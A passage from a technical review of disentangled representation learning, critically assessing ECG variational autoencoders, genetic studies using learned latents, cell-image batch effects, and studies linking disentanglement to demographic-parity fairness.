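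Patlatzoglou and colleagues take the gap in performance between the small network and the weighted sum as a sign that the latents are still entangled. But better-separated latents need not narrow the gap, because a weighted sum predicts about equally well from any rotation of the latents. Even with perfect separation, some relations would not be straight lines. If an interval is dangerous when it is very short or very long, a weighted sum will miss this even when the interval has its own latent. Most of the lost performance therefore comes from using a simple predictor rather than from disentangling the latents. A model that added up one curve per latent could capture such effects and still be readable, but Patlatzoglou and colleagues didn't try one.

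It is also unclear how much of the accuracy lost through compression was worth keeping. A deep network that Patlatzoglou and colleagues had trained on original beats performed 9% worse on average when given rebuilt ones. A network trained on rebuilt beats did about equally well on both kinds. The first network had evidently relied on fine details that the VAE discards. Some of these may be real signs of disease, but others may be traces of muscle activity or pacemaker spikes, which could lead a model to wrong predictions.

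SCAN, the least accurate method in the table, offers a different kind of explanation. It is a second VAE that links labels to the latents in both directions, so a doctor can enter an age and see how the typical beat changes. For older patients it showed longer PR intervals and weaker QRS complexes, among other changes that cardiologists already associate with ageing. This agreement is reassuring, but averaging the beats of older and younger patients separately might show much the same changes.

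Patlatzoglou and colleagues did not measure disentanglement, because nobody knows the true factors behind an ECG and they considered the available measures unreliable. They also did not compare their method with a plain autoencoder or principal component analysis. The study gives a good estimate of how much predictive performance is lost with this kind of explanation, but it can't show how much doctors would benefit, because no clinicians tried the explanations.

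### FactorECG and simpler codes

The approach goes back at least to FactorECG, which van de Leur, Bos and colleagues (2022) described in *Inherently explainable deep neural network-based interpretation of electrocardiograms using variational auto-encoders*. FactorECG turns a typical beat into 21 latents, passes them to a conventional prediction model and shows how each latent alters the trace. Patlatzoglou and colleagues found that such latents performed clearly worse than deep networks that read the full ten seconds, although they note that earlier work had suggested the latents could match them.

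The review *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony* also describes a test of FactorECG on a clinical problem. Some patients with heart failure receive a pacemaker that makes the lower chambers contract together, but not all of them benefit. Researchers applied FactorECG to 1,306 ECGs taken before the operation to predict which patients would die or need a transplant or a mechanical pump. Its c-statistic, which has the same scale as the AUC, was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the area of the QRS complex and 0.57 for the criteria in European guidelines. That is a useful improvement, but 21 latents describe a beat in much more detail than one measurement or a short rule, so an entangled code might have done equally well.

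A later study of the same treatment, *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm*, had to use a retrained model because the original accepted typical beats from only one manufacturer's system. The retrained model performed as well as the original. However, any retraining requires checking again what each latent means, because a new run can arrange the same information differently.

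Harvey, Shomaji and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with simpler codes in *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks*. They reduced each typical beat from about 1.07 million ECGs to 30 numbers in seven ways. They then used boosted trees to predict two conditions from each code. One was weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber, defined as pushing out at most 35% of its blood per beat. The other was bundle branch block, a delay in one of the two main pathways that activate the lower chambers. The table gives the AUC for five of the codes.

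| Code | Weak pumping | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.799 | 0.944 | 0.964 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.939 | 0.962 |
| VAE without the KL penalty | 0.820 | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.819 | 0.951 | 0.969 |
| β-VAE (β = 3) | 0.812 | 0.947 | 0.969 |

The two other codes came from β-VAEs whose β changed during training. They did about as well as the ordinary VAE's code, so a stronger penalty brought no gain. The code from the VAE with no KL penalty was among the best on all three tasks, although only the noise in that model's latents pushes it towards disentanglement. Boosted trees split on one latent at a time, so this experiment was a fair test of whether separated latents help.

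The differences are small, and Harvey and colleagues report only one result for each code, so some of the gaps may be due to chance. Their β-VAE rebuilt the beats more accurately than their ordinary VAE, although a heavier penalty should normally make reconstruction worse. Principal component analysis predicted the exact percentage of blood pumped slightly better than all the autoencoders did, despite coming last at detecting weak hearts. Harvey and colleagues did not measure disentanglement or ask anyone to interpret the latents, so a β-VAE might still be easier to understand, but its usefulness for prediction is not evidence that disentanglement helps.

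Researchers can also use labels to organise the latents. *Explainable ECG analysis by explicit information disentanglement with VAEs* (Van der Valk, Atsma and colleagues, 2025) divides them into one block for the diagnosis and another for everything else. This could make the relevant latents easier to find, but it requires choosing the diagnosis before training.

### Latents as traits in genetic studies

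Geneticists instead use the latents as traits in genome-wide association studies. They test a very large number of places where people's DNA differs to see whether each variant goes with a higher or lower value of a trait. A region of DNA that contains such a variant is a *locus*. The usual ECG traits are standard measurements like the PR interval, but a latent may capture something that no standard measurement does.

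This kind of study tests one latent at a time, so unlike a weighted sum, it depends on how the code arranges its information. Suppose two independent latents, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each have variance 1, and a variant raises $z_1$ by a small amount $\delta$ without affecting $z_2$. After a rotation by 45 degrees, each latent shifts by only $\delta/\sqrt{2}$. The strength of the evidence grows with the number of people times the square of the shift, so a study of the rotated latents would need about twice as many people to find the variant. But if the variant raises both $z_1$ and $z_2$ by $\delta$, the rotated latent $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ shifts by $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$, and the study needs only half as many people as it would with the original latents. Disentangled latents therefore have the advantage only when variants tend to affect one factor at a time.

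Sieliwonczyk, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants*, trained a VAE on about a million ECGs from the Boston hospital. They then used its 20 active latents as traits for 31,118 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The latents yielded 65 genetic loci, and 11 standard measurements from the same people yielded 51. Of these loci, 38 were in both sets, 27 came only from the latents, and 13 came only from the standard measurements.

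Most of the 27 were already known. Of all 65 loci, only one, near the gene *NRP1*, had no link to the ECG in the catalogue of earlier studies. Other researchers had found most of the loci using conventional traits, often in larger groups of people. To look for more new loci, Sieliwonczyk and colleagues relaxed their threshold, which gave 46 candidates, and tested these on another 18,987 participants. Six replicated, with an effect in the same direction and a p-value below 0.05. About one of the 46 would pass such a test by chance (46 × 0.025 ≈ 1.2), so most of the six are probably real. The standard measurements had also picked up two of the six at the same threshold, but would have missed the other four in these data.

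This is a real scientific gain, but it is hard to credit to disentanglement. The latents contain more information than the standard measurements, which cover durations, rates and the directions of the waves but not their height or detailed shape. Several of the measurements also nearly repeat one another, such as heart rate and the time between beats. Sieliwonczyk and colleagues did not test principal components or another entangled code, a comparison that would have shown how much disentanglement contributed.

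They also chose a weak penalty, setting β to 0.25 after trying values from 0.1 to 10, because it gave accurate reconstructions and clear traversals. This is a quarter of the weight in an ordinary VAE, although the penalty's effective strength also depends on how a model scales its reconstruction error. As evidence that the latents were separate, they report that only one pair had a correlation above 0.3. But principal components are uncorrelated too, and uncorrelated latents can still mix factors. The latents were also much less separate genetically, with genetic correlations, which measure how far the same variants influence two traits, reaching 0.79 between some pairs. Many variants therefore seem to affect several latents at once, and separation can be a disadvantage when they do.

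Yeung, van de Leur and colleagues provide more direct evidence on this point in *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* (2025). They adapted a FactorECG-type β-VAE with 32 latents to UK Biobank and used genetic data from 40,815 people. Their main analysis found 164 loci, and a joint analysis of genetically related latents added six. Of these 170 loci, 29 were absent from the catalogue of earlier ECG studies, including 23 from the main analysis. But 17 of those 23 did not meet a stricter significance threshold that accounts for testing many latents, and they had no second group of people in which to confirm any of the new loci. They compared their loci with published studies, not with results from standard measurements in the same participants, so the comparison can't show whether those measurements would have missed the new loci.

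Yeung and colleagues report that disentanglement succeeded for only 21 of the 32 latents. The other 11 captured subtle changes, barely varied from person to person and remained correlated with other latents. Yet these 11 yielded 73 of the 164 loci, more per latent than the 21 disentangled ones, so clean separation was evidently not necessary for finding genes. They also warn that statistically independent latents do not correspond to separate biological functions, since most latents were linked to several groups of genes.

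In both studies, researchers could change the latents associated with a variant and use the decoder to draw how the variant alters the heartbeat, which a table of measurements can't show. Both teams put such drawings online, and they may help researchers form hypotheses. But an entangled VAE could produce the same drawings, because the decoder combines all the latents before it draws.

### Separating biology from laboratory effects

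Photographs of cells provide the clearest evidence that arrangement itself matters. To find out what genes and drugs do, biologists disable a gene or add a compound, stain the cells and photograph them. The photographs also differ between microscopes, laboratories and plates (the trays that hold the samples) for reasons unrelated to biology. These *batch effects* can mislead a classifier. If the treated cells happen to be on brighter plates, for instance, the classifier may learn to recognise brightness and then fail on new plates.

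Nelson and colleagues, whose combination of a plain autoencoder and independent component analysis did well on synthetic images, also applied independent component analysis to the latents of OpenPhenom, a large model trained to fill in hidden parts of cell images. They first *whitened* the latents, using principal component analysis to make them uncorrelated and equally variable, and then rotated them with independent component analysis. As a control, they rotated the whitened latents randomly instead.

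Most other studies lack this kind of matched comparison. The researchers trained boosted trees on 80% of the plates to tell cells with a disabled gene from untreated cells, then tested them on the other 20%. The table gives the AUC for each gene.

| Disabled gene | Original code | Whitened | Whitened, independent components | Whitened, random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CYP11B1* | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
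| *EIF3H* | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| *HCK* | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| *MTOR* | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| *PLK1* | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| *SRC* | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

Independent components beat the random rotation for all six genes, by between 0.02 and 0.04. The gain is modest, but extra information can't explain it. A practitioner would care more about the comparison with whitening alone, which is simpler, and there the average gain is only about 0.015. The result also depends on the trees, since logistic regression with its usual penalty would do equally well with both rotated codes.

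Nelson and colleagues conclude that their method disentangles biological variation from batch effects. They didn't know the true factors for the cells, so they measured how concentrated the useful information was in a few latents. With independent components, the most useful quarter of the latents had an AUC 39% higher than the rest, compared with 29% for the random rotation. This shows that the biological signal was concentrated in fewer latents, but those latents could still contain information about the plate. Trying to predict the plate from them would test this more directly. The experiment also tested only classifiers, so it doesn't show whether biologists would find the new latents easier to interpret.

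### Borrowing factors from synthetic images

*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* deals more directly with interpretation. Its method first uses DINO, a network trained on unlabelled ordinary photographs, to turn each image into 768 numbers. A VAE with ten latents then learns the factors from pairs of artificial pictures of simple textured shapes. The pictures in each pair differ in one factor, such as texture, colour, shape or size. Finally, the VAE continues training on unlabelled microscope images. The table compares the accuracy of two small neural networks, one that classifies the microscope images from the ten latents and one that uses the 768 numbers directly.

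| Images | Ten latents | 768 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plankton, lensless microscope | 94.6% | 99.5% |
| Plankton, WHOI collection | 63.2% | 97.2% |
| Yeast vacuoles | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| Human cervical cells | 73.0% | 95.0% |

The paper presents this loss as a trade-off for interpretability, but the latents are also 758 fewer in number, as well as being meant to be disentangled. Testing ten principal components or a plain autoencoder with ten latents would have shown how much of the loss came from compression alone. A more difficult comparison for the cervical cells is the 78.9% that earlier researchers reached with hand-designed measurements of the nucleus and the surrounding cell, which are already interpretable.

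After the extra training on microscope images, DCI Disentanglement on the artificial pictures fell from 0.44 to between 0.33 and 0.41, so the model kept much of its modest separation. On the lensless plankton images, the researchers could compare some latents with direct measurements. The size latent matched the measured area closely (a correlation of 0.91, ignoring the sign), the colour latent matched the amount of red less closely (0.72), and the shape latent's match was weaker still.

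In one example, the researchers left a plankton species, *Arcella*, out of the training images, and the classifier then identified it with high confidence as another species, *Euplotes*. *Arcella*'s latents for colour and size were close to those of *Euplotes*, but its latents for shape and texture were far from them. A biologist who saw this could suspect a new species, or a known one reacting to a change in its environment, and would know which properties to examine. The researchers didn't test this with biologists.

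## Fairness when the sensitive attribute is unrecorded and independent of the target

Researchers also expected disentanglement to improve fairness. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, ran the first large test of this, using the models from the comparison that had cast doubt on unsupervised disentanglement. In their setting, a model predicts a target $y$, and its predictions should not depend on a *sensitive attribute* $s$, such as sex or race. Many fairness methods need each person's value of $s$ during training, but here nobody has recorded it, perhaps to protect privacy or because nobody has thought of it as a source of bias. The target and the sensitive attribute are also independent, so each outcome is equally common in every group.

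The fairness condition is *demographic parity*, which requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group:

$$p(\hat{y} = a \mid s = s_1) = p(\hat{y} = a \mid s = s_2) \quad \text{for every outcome } a \text{ and all groups } s_1, s_2.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. Independence of $y$ and $s$ does not guarantee this, because the model receives neither of them, only an input $x$, such as a photograph, that depends on both. Suppose a camera in a car is meant to detect drowsy drivers. Drowsiness may be equally common among people with dark and light skin, but if the camera shows dark faces poorly in dim light, the model may still warn one group more often than the other.

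### An optimal prediction that is unfair

Locatello and colleagues proved that even the best possible prediction from $x$ can violate demographic parity. Their proof uses two independent yes-or-no variables, the target $y$ and the sensitive attribute $s$, and the input $x = \min(y, s)$, which is 1 only when both are 1. For example, $y could be an illness and $x$ a test that detects it only in people from group $s = 1$. If $y$ and $s$ are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, their four combinations are equally likely.

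| Illness $y$ | Group $s$ | Test result $x$ | Probability of illness given $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

A positive test makes the illness certain. A negative test leaves three equally likely cases, and the person is ill in only one of them. Now suppose a classifier predicts illness with exactly these probabilities. In group 0 every test is negative, so it predicts illness for 1/3 of people. In group 1 half of the tests are positive, so the figure is

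$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The illness is equally common in both groups, but the classifier predicts it twice as often in group 1. The same thing happens with unequal coins. If $y = 1$ has probability $b$ and $s = 1$ has probability $q$, the gap between the groups works out as

$$\frac{b(1-b)}{1-bq},$$

which is above zero whenever some people are ill and others are not.

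This classifier is perfect in the theorem's sense, which means only that its probabilities are exactly right given the input. Its predictions are still wrong a third of the time. A classifier that always picks the more likely outcome would be right 75% of the time, but it would be even less fair because it would predict illness for half of group 1 and for nobody in group 0.

### Why separate latents might help

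Suppose a code has one latent, $r_y$, that depends only on the target and another, $r_s$, that depends only on the sensitive attribute. Since $y$ and $s$ are independent, $r_s$ carries no information about $y$, and the best prediction doesn't need it:

$$p(y \mid r_y, r_s) = p(y \mid r_y).$$

A classifier trained to predict $y$ can therefore learn to ignore $r_s$, even if the sensitive latent hasn't been identified. Its predictions then depend only on $r_y$, which has the same distribution in every group, so they satisfy demographic parity. Locatello and colleagues hoped that this would even protect people against unanticipated biases.

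In the illness example, however, no such code exists. The model computes its code from $x$, a single yes or no, so the code can only copy $x$, relabel it or discard it. Suppose a classifier predicts illness with probability $a$ after a positive test and $c$ after a negative one. It then predicts illness for a share $c$ of group 0 and $(a + c)/2$ of group 1. The two shares are equal only if $a = c$, so the classifier must ignore the test and is right half the time. Locatello and colleagues concede in a footnote that disentanglement may not help in such cases.

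So the example shows the effect of lost information, not of entanglement. If $x$ completely determined $y$, the optimal classifier would always predict $y$ correctly, however thoroughly $x$ mixed $y$ with $s$. Its predictions would then be independent of $s$, because $y$ is.

Disentanglement has a better chance of helping when the information is present but the classifier can't extract it properly. Locatello and colleagues give as their second reason for concern that a real classifier may fail to undo the mixing, since training doesn't specifically reward it for doing so. For example, suppose that for the discs that vary in size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, the target is whether a disc is larger than average and the sensitive attribute is whether it is brighter than average. A weighted sum of the rotated code's latents recovers size exactly, because $z_1 = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. But a decision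 tree limited to one split can use only one latent. If it classifies a disc as large whenever $u_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ is positive, it is right 75% of the time, but it classifies 75% of bright discs as large and only 25% of dim ones.

If the first latent is instead $z_1$ plus random noise that has the same variance as $z_2$ but is independent of brightness, a single split on that latent is also right 75% of the time, but it calls exactly half of the discs large in each group. Both classifiers make equally many mistakes, but only the one that uses the rotated code makes mistakes that favour a group. In this setting, the most anyone can claim for disentanglement is that a classifier's errors should not depend on the sensitive attribute.

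### The experiment

Locatello and colleagues reused 12,600 models from their earlier comparison, which covered seven image sets. Four were dSprites and three altered versions of it, with random colours, noisy backgrounds or patches of the painting *The Scream* behind the shapes. The others were Cars3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, which consists of photographs of toys.

None of these images shows people, so the researchers used ordinary factors as targets and sensitive attributes, testing every possible pair. In Shapes3D, for example, one classifier predicts an object's shape while wall colour is treated as sensitive. The dataset's six factors give 30 ordered pairs. The classifiers were gradient boosted trees, each trained on a code with 10,000 labelled examples of the target and no information about which factor was sensitive. The researchers trained more than 90,000 classifiers.

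To measure violations of demographic parity, Locatello and colleagues compared the distribution of predictions in each group with the distribution overall:

$$\text{unfairness}(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \mathrm{TV}\big(p(\hat{y}),\, p(\hat{y}\mid s)\big).$$

$|S|$ is the number of values the sensitive factor can take. TV is the total variation distance, which Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) define in *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* as half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the illness example, the classifier that uses the exact probabilities predicts illness for 1/2 of people overall, 1/3 of group 0 and 2/3 of group 1. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 1/6, so the unfairness is 1/6, or about 17%. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups of equal size, the unfairness is always half the gap between the two groups'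 rates.

A code's unfairness score is the average over all pairs of factors. On five of the seven image sets, scores reached 15–25%, even though every target was independent of every sensitive factor. Scores also varied widely between codes for the same images.

Averaging over pairs makes the score stable but could hide a serious problem with one pair, and demographic parity can hide problems too. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are ill, and a classifier is always right about one group but guesses at random, with even odds, for the other. It predicts illness for half of each group, so its unfairness score is zero, although all its mistakes are in one group. It would fail *equalised odds*, which *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) defines as equal true positive and false positive rates in every group. When the target and the sensitive attribute are independent,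 equalised odds is strictly more demanding, since any classifier that satisfies it also satisfies demographic parity. It would have been the more informative test here. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019), a reviewer asked what justified the choice of demographic parity.

### Which disentanglement scores went with fairness

Locatello and colleagues then ranked the codes by disentanglement and by unfairness and correlated the two rankings. For five of their six disentanglement scores, more disentangled codes tended to be fairer on all the image sets. DCI Disentanglement had the strongest correlation, followed by MIG, the BetaVAE score, the FactorVAE score and the SAP score, which compares how well each factor's two most predictive latents predict it. Locatello and colleagues caution that these correlations depend on which models they included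 and might differ for another collection.

The sixth score, Modularity, had no consistent relation with fairness. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because Modularity measures whether each latent carries information about only one factor, which is what disentanglement means. The result may be because Modularity gives every latent equal weight, even one that carries almost no information and that no classifier would use. DCI Disentanglement gives such latents little weight.

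The way DCI Disentanglement is computed also partly explains its strong result. In their earlier comparison, Locatello and colleagues computed it from boosted trees trained on 10,000 examples to predict each factor. The fairness study trained the same kind of trees, on the same number of examples, to predict the targets, so the score comes close to describing the classifiers whose fairness was being measured. The score is low when trees for different factors rely on the same latents, and in those cases a change in the sensitive factor is likely to alter the prediction of the target.

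That doesn't make the correlation spurious, since sharing latents is how disentanglement's supporters expect unfairness to arise. But the result may not carry over to other classifiers. A logistic regression with the usual L2 penalty makes identical predictions from a disentangled code and any rotation of it, so it is equally fair with both. Locatello and colleagues report no fairness results for logistic regression. They used trees instead because trees were more accurate.

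### Fairness as a by-product of accuracy

The main objection to the study is that disentangled representations might look fairer only because the trees make fewer errors with them. When the target and the sensitive attribute are independent, a classifier that is always right is fair, so any unfairness must come from errors.

One can work out exactly how far accuracy limits unfairness. Let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be a classifier's error rates in two groups. The share of a group for which it predicts illness can differ from the share who are ill by at most the group's error rate, because only errors can make the two differ. Since the illness is equally common in both groups, it follows that

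$$\big|p(\hat{y}=1\mid s=1) - p(\hat{y}=1\mid s=0)\big| \le e_0 + e_1.$$

A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time in each group can have a gap of at most two percentage points, whatever code it uses. The tree that splits the rotated disc code once is wrong 25% of the time in each group and has a gap of 50 points, the largest possible at that error rate. The tree that uses the noisy latent has the same error rates but no gap. So accuracy limits unfairness, but disentanglement might still affect how unfair a classifier is within that limit.

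The ceiling is so strict because the sensitive attribute is independent of the target. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) makes the same point about dSprites, where training for accuracy already favours demographic parity unless someone correlates the target with the sensitive attribute. When an outcome is more common in one group than another, accuracy and fairness conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that, in that case, features satisfying both demographic parity and equalised odds carry no predictive signal.

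Locatello and colleagues knew that codes with higher disentanglement scores tended to give more accurate trees, and they found that codes with more accurate trees were also consistently fairer. Accuracy could therefore explain a link between disentanglement and fairness, so they asked whether the more disentangled of two codes is also fairer when both give equally accurate trees.

Few codes had exactly the same accuracy, so the researchers used an adjustment that Nai and colleagues later applied to abstract reasoning. For unfairness and each disentanglement score, the researchers subtracted the average score of a code's five closest neighbours from the code's own score. The neighbours here were the codes whose trees had the most similar accuracy, averaged over all the factors. If a code has an unfairness of 8% and its neighbours average 10%, its adjusted unfairness is −2 points, which means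 it is fairer than expected for its accuracy.

After the adjustment, more disentangled codes still tended to be fairer, but the correlations were weaker and there were more exceptions. Modularity again had no consistent relation with fairness. On Shapes3D, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores also no longer correlated with fairness. On SmallNORB, the only set of photographs, the exceptions were DCI Disentanglement, MIG, SAP and Modularity, which include the two scores that matter most here. One image set is too few to show that photographs were the reason, but these exceptions are a concern if the method is meant for real data.

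The team also checked that the adjusted scores still measured disentanglement. On most image sets, the adjusted scores correlated with one another and with the original ones, though SmallNORB was again an exception. Latent traversals for the Shapes3D model with the highest adjusted MIG also looked well separated.

### How much the adjustment can show

The adjustment uses a code's average accuracy over all the factors, but only the errors on the target matter for a particular prediction. Two codes can have the same average while one is bad at predicting shape and the other is bad at predicting lighting. If mistakes about shape depend more on the other factors than mistakes about lighting do, the first code will be less fair, and adjusting for the average won't account for this. Matching codes on their accuracy for each target separately would be a stricter test.

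The researchers also did not vary disentanglement on purpose, so the remaining correlation could be due to something else that differs between equally accurate codes, such as the strength of the VAE's penalty.

However, the adjustment for accuracy may remove too much, as it may have for abstract reasoning. If separate factors make the trees more accurate and therefore fairer, the adjustment subtracts a real benefit. The true effect of disentanglement would then lie between the adjusted and unadjusted correlations.

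For a practitioner, though, the adjusted result matters more. Almost everyone wants an accurate model anyway, and there are many ways to get one, such as using a larger network or collecting more labels. In this setting, any of these would also lower the maximum possible unfairness. Disentanglement is worth pursuing for fairness only if it improves fairness beyond what extra accuracy would, and the evidence for that is a weak correlation with several exceptions.

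### Choosing the most accurate classifier

Even if disentangled codes are fairer, a practitioner still has to find one, and the usual disentanglement scores require labels for all the factors. Locatello and colleagues suggested choosing the code that gives the most accurate classifier, which requires labels only for the target. To test this, they repeatedly picked an image set, a random seed, a target and a sensitive factor, and trained a classifier on every code with that image set and seed. With six VAE variants and six regularisation strengths, that would be 36 codes. The most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time.

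Locatello and colleagues explain this by treating disentanglement as a common cause of accuracy and fairness. If separated factors make a classifier both more accurate and fairer, and nothing else affects both, then the most accurate classifier should have the most disentangled code and therefore be the fairest. A NeurIPS reviewer had given the same reasoning and suggested a diagram of it, which the final paper includes. But Locatello and colleagues accept that disentanglement is probably not the only common cause, and that choosing by accuracy is therefore not guaranteed to be fairer than choosing at random.

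The result can be explained without disentanglement. When the target and the sensitive attribute are independent, fewer errors leave less room for unfairness, so the most accurate classifier would usually be fairer even if all the codes were equally entangled. The 84.2% figure is good evidence that accuracy is a useful guide to fairness in this setting, but it does little to explain why. It also counts only how often the chosen classifier was fairer, not by how much. And a random choice among 36 models of very uneven quality is a weak baseline, since nobody would deploy a classifier without looking at its accuracy.

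In the illness example, choosing by accuracy fails badly because the most accurate classifier predicts illness for half of one group and nobody in the other, while the only fair classifiers ignore the test. Choosing by accuracy works when some available code allows nearly correct predictions for everyone, but not when the input lacks the information needed to predict well for one group, as with the camera that shows dark faces poorly. That case is probably more worrying in practice, and no choice of code can fix it, because the missing information has to come from a better camera or additional data.

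### Replications and later readings

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, the closest follow-up and the work of an overlapping team, repeated the fairness test on models trained with image pairs, using the same trees and the same unfairness score. Disentanglement scores again correlated with fairness. The reconstruction part of the training loss correlated with fairness just as strongly, and it can be computed without factor labels. When the team used this loss to choose among models trained on pairs that differed in a single factor, the resulting classifiers were fairer than those selected by accuracy with the 2019 method.

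This makes the approach more practical, since someone could choose a code before knowing either the target or the sensitive attribute. It is still unclear why the chosen codes are fairer. In the same experiments, models with a low loss generally also allowed more accurate predictions of the factors, so the loss may predict fairness only because it predicts accuracy. The fairness results for these models don't include the adjustment used in the 2019 study.

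Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, also applied the unfairness score to codes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the family of models that includes InfoGAN. They trained these networks with no disentanglement penalty, then looked for ten perpendicular directions in the network's internal space along which the images changed in distinct ways. They used an image's position along each direction as its code, and trained an encoder to compute this code from the image.

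These GAN codes were about as fair as the VAEs' codes, slightly less fair on Shapes3D and slightly fairer on Cars3D, and their scores varied less between runs. The comparison is approximate because Khrulkov and colleagues had to read the VAEs' scores off published plots. A special training penalty is therefore not necessary for this level of fairness, but disentanglement may be, because the GAN codes were also about as disentangled as the VAEs'. Khrulkov and colleagues did not report the classifiers' accuracy, so we cannot tell whether codes with equal accuracy differed in fairness.

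*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) provides a partial replication. It proposes a disentanglement score that needs no factor labels and finds a high rank correlation between that score and the fairness measure on dSprites. Because the relation also appears with this new score, it is less likely to be an artifact of DCI Disentanglement and its trees. But the paper reuses dSprites and the fairness measure from the earlier work, and the correlation doesn't address the objection about accuracy.

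Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020) found in *README* that, on photographs of faces, predictions from β-VAE and FactorVAE codes were somewhat fairer but less accurate than those from an ordinary VAE. Greater accuracy did not bring greater fairness, but the attributes were correlated, and the researchers used labels for the sensitive attribute to choose which latents to remove.

Some later accounts overstate the 2019 finding. Wan and colleagues write in their survey of fairness methods that the experiments show disentangled representations can improve fairness, but the experiments found only a correlation across trained models. The original paper's abstract suggests that disentanglement may be useful, but a later passage concludes that disentangled codes allow fairer classifiers regardless of accuracy. Locatello (2021) recounts the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure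 in Machine Learning*, where the corresponding passage claims only that such codes "might help".

None of these studies compares a disentangled code with a rotation of it. Researchers could easily do this with the existing models by rotating each code, training new trees and checking whether the predictions become less fair. Trees handle rotated codes badly, so some of any change would come from lower accuracy. To remove this effect, researchers could train the trees for the disentangled code on fewer labels, until both sets of predictions were equally accurate for each target. If the predictions from the rotated code were still less fair, the difference would come from how the errors were distributed across the groups, as with the two trees for the discs.

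All of this evidence, except the study of faces, also relies on training images in which the factors are independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) found that when two factors were correlated in the training images, the unfairness between them tracked the strength of the correlation.

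## Fairness when the sensitive attribute and the target are correlated

In most decisions about people, the outcome is more common in some groups than in others. In a widely used data set from the 1994 US census, for example, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls correlation between the target and the sensitive attribute "the common scenario". Locatello and colleagues left this case out of their fairness study, in which the two variables were always independent.

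The argument that disentanglement improves fairness requires the target and the sensitive attribute to be independent. When they are correlated, a model with independent latents fits the data best by mixing the two in its latents. Even if training produces a latent that tracks only the target, that latent has a different distribution in each group, so predictions based on it can violate demographic parity.

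### Independent latents cannot match correlated factors

A VAE assumes a fixed distribution $p(c)$ in which the latents are independent. Suppose that the true factors, with distribution $p^*(z)$, are dependent, but that some smooth, invertible function turns $p^*(z)$ into $p(c)$. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Frederik Träuble and colleagues prove that the model can then match the distribution of the data exactly if and only if its latents are entangled (Proposition 1).

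Suppose that each latent controls one factor. Since the latents are independent, the factors in the generated pictures are independent too, so some combinations appear more often than in the training data. A model trained on pictures of people, with one latent for height and another for foot length, would generate too many tall people with tiny feet.

The discs from earlier make this concrete. Let size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ be standard Gaussians again, but with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum has variance $1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6$, and their difference has variance $1 + 1 - 2(0.8) = 0.4$. Rescaling both gives

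$$c_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{3.6}}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{0.4}}.$$

Each latent now has variance 1, and they are independent for the same reason as the rotated pair $u_1$ and $u_2$. The VAE assumes both properties, so a model that uses these latents can fit the data perfectly. But each latent mixes both factors. For example, $c_1$ has a correlation of 0.95 with both size and brightness.

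A model with one latent for size and one for brightness cannot fit as well. However it scales them, the KL divergence between the true distribution of the factors and the model's is at least

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.8^2) \approx 0.51 \text{ nats per picture}.$$

In the impossibility theorem of 2019, disentangled and entangled models fit the data equally well. Here the problem is worse, because the entangled model fits better. A disentangled model that could learn a correlated $p(c)$ would only match the entangled model's fit, so fit would still not distinguish them.

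Real VAEs do not fit their data perfectly, and they have other tendencies that may help disentanglement. For example, they tend to give latents perpendicular effects on the image, and Simon and colleagues' result for correlated factors relies on this property. So Träuble and colleagues conclude only that the methods may have a bias against disentanglement, and they ran experiments to see how much it matters.

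### The experiments on correlated images

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without any supervision. They made five data sets, each with one correlated pair of factors, by drawing the two values with probability

$$p(z_1, z_2) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(z_1 - \alpha z_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the two factors on the same scale, and a smaller $\sigma$ means a stronger correlation. All other factors remained independent. For each data set and correlation strength, the same six VAE variants as in the 2019 comparison were trained with six regularisation strengths and five random seeds.

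They then measured how much the two correlated factors shared latents. They trained boosted trees to predict each factor from the latents, and linked each factor to the latents the trees used. The entanglement score is the highest importance threshold at which a chain of links still connects the two factors after weaker links are removed. The table gives averages over 180 models.

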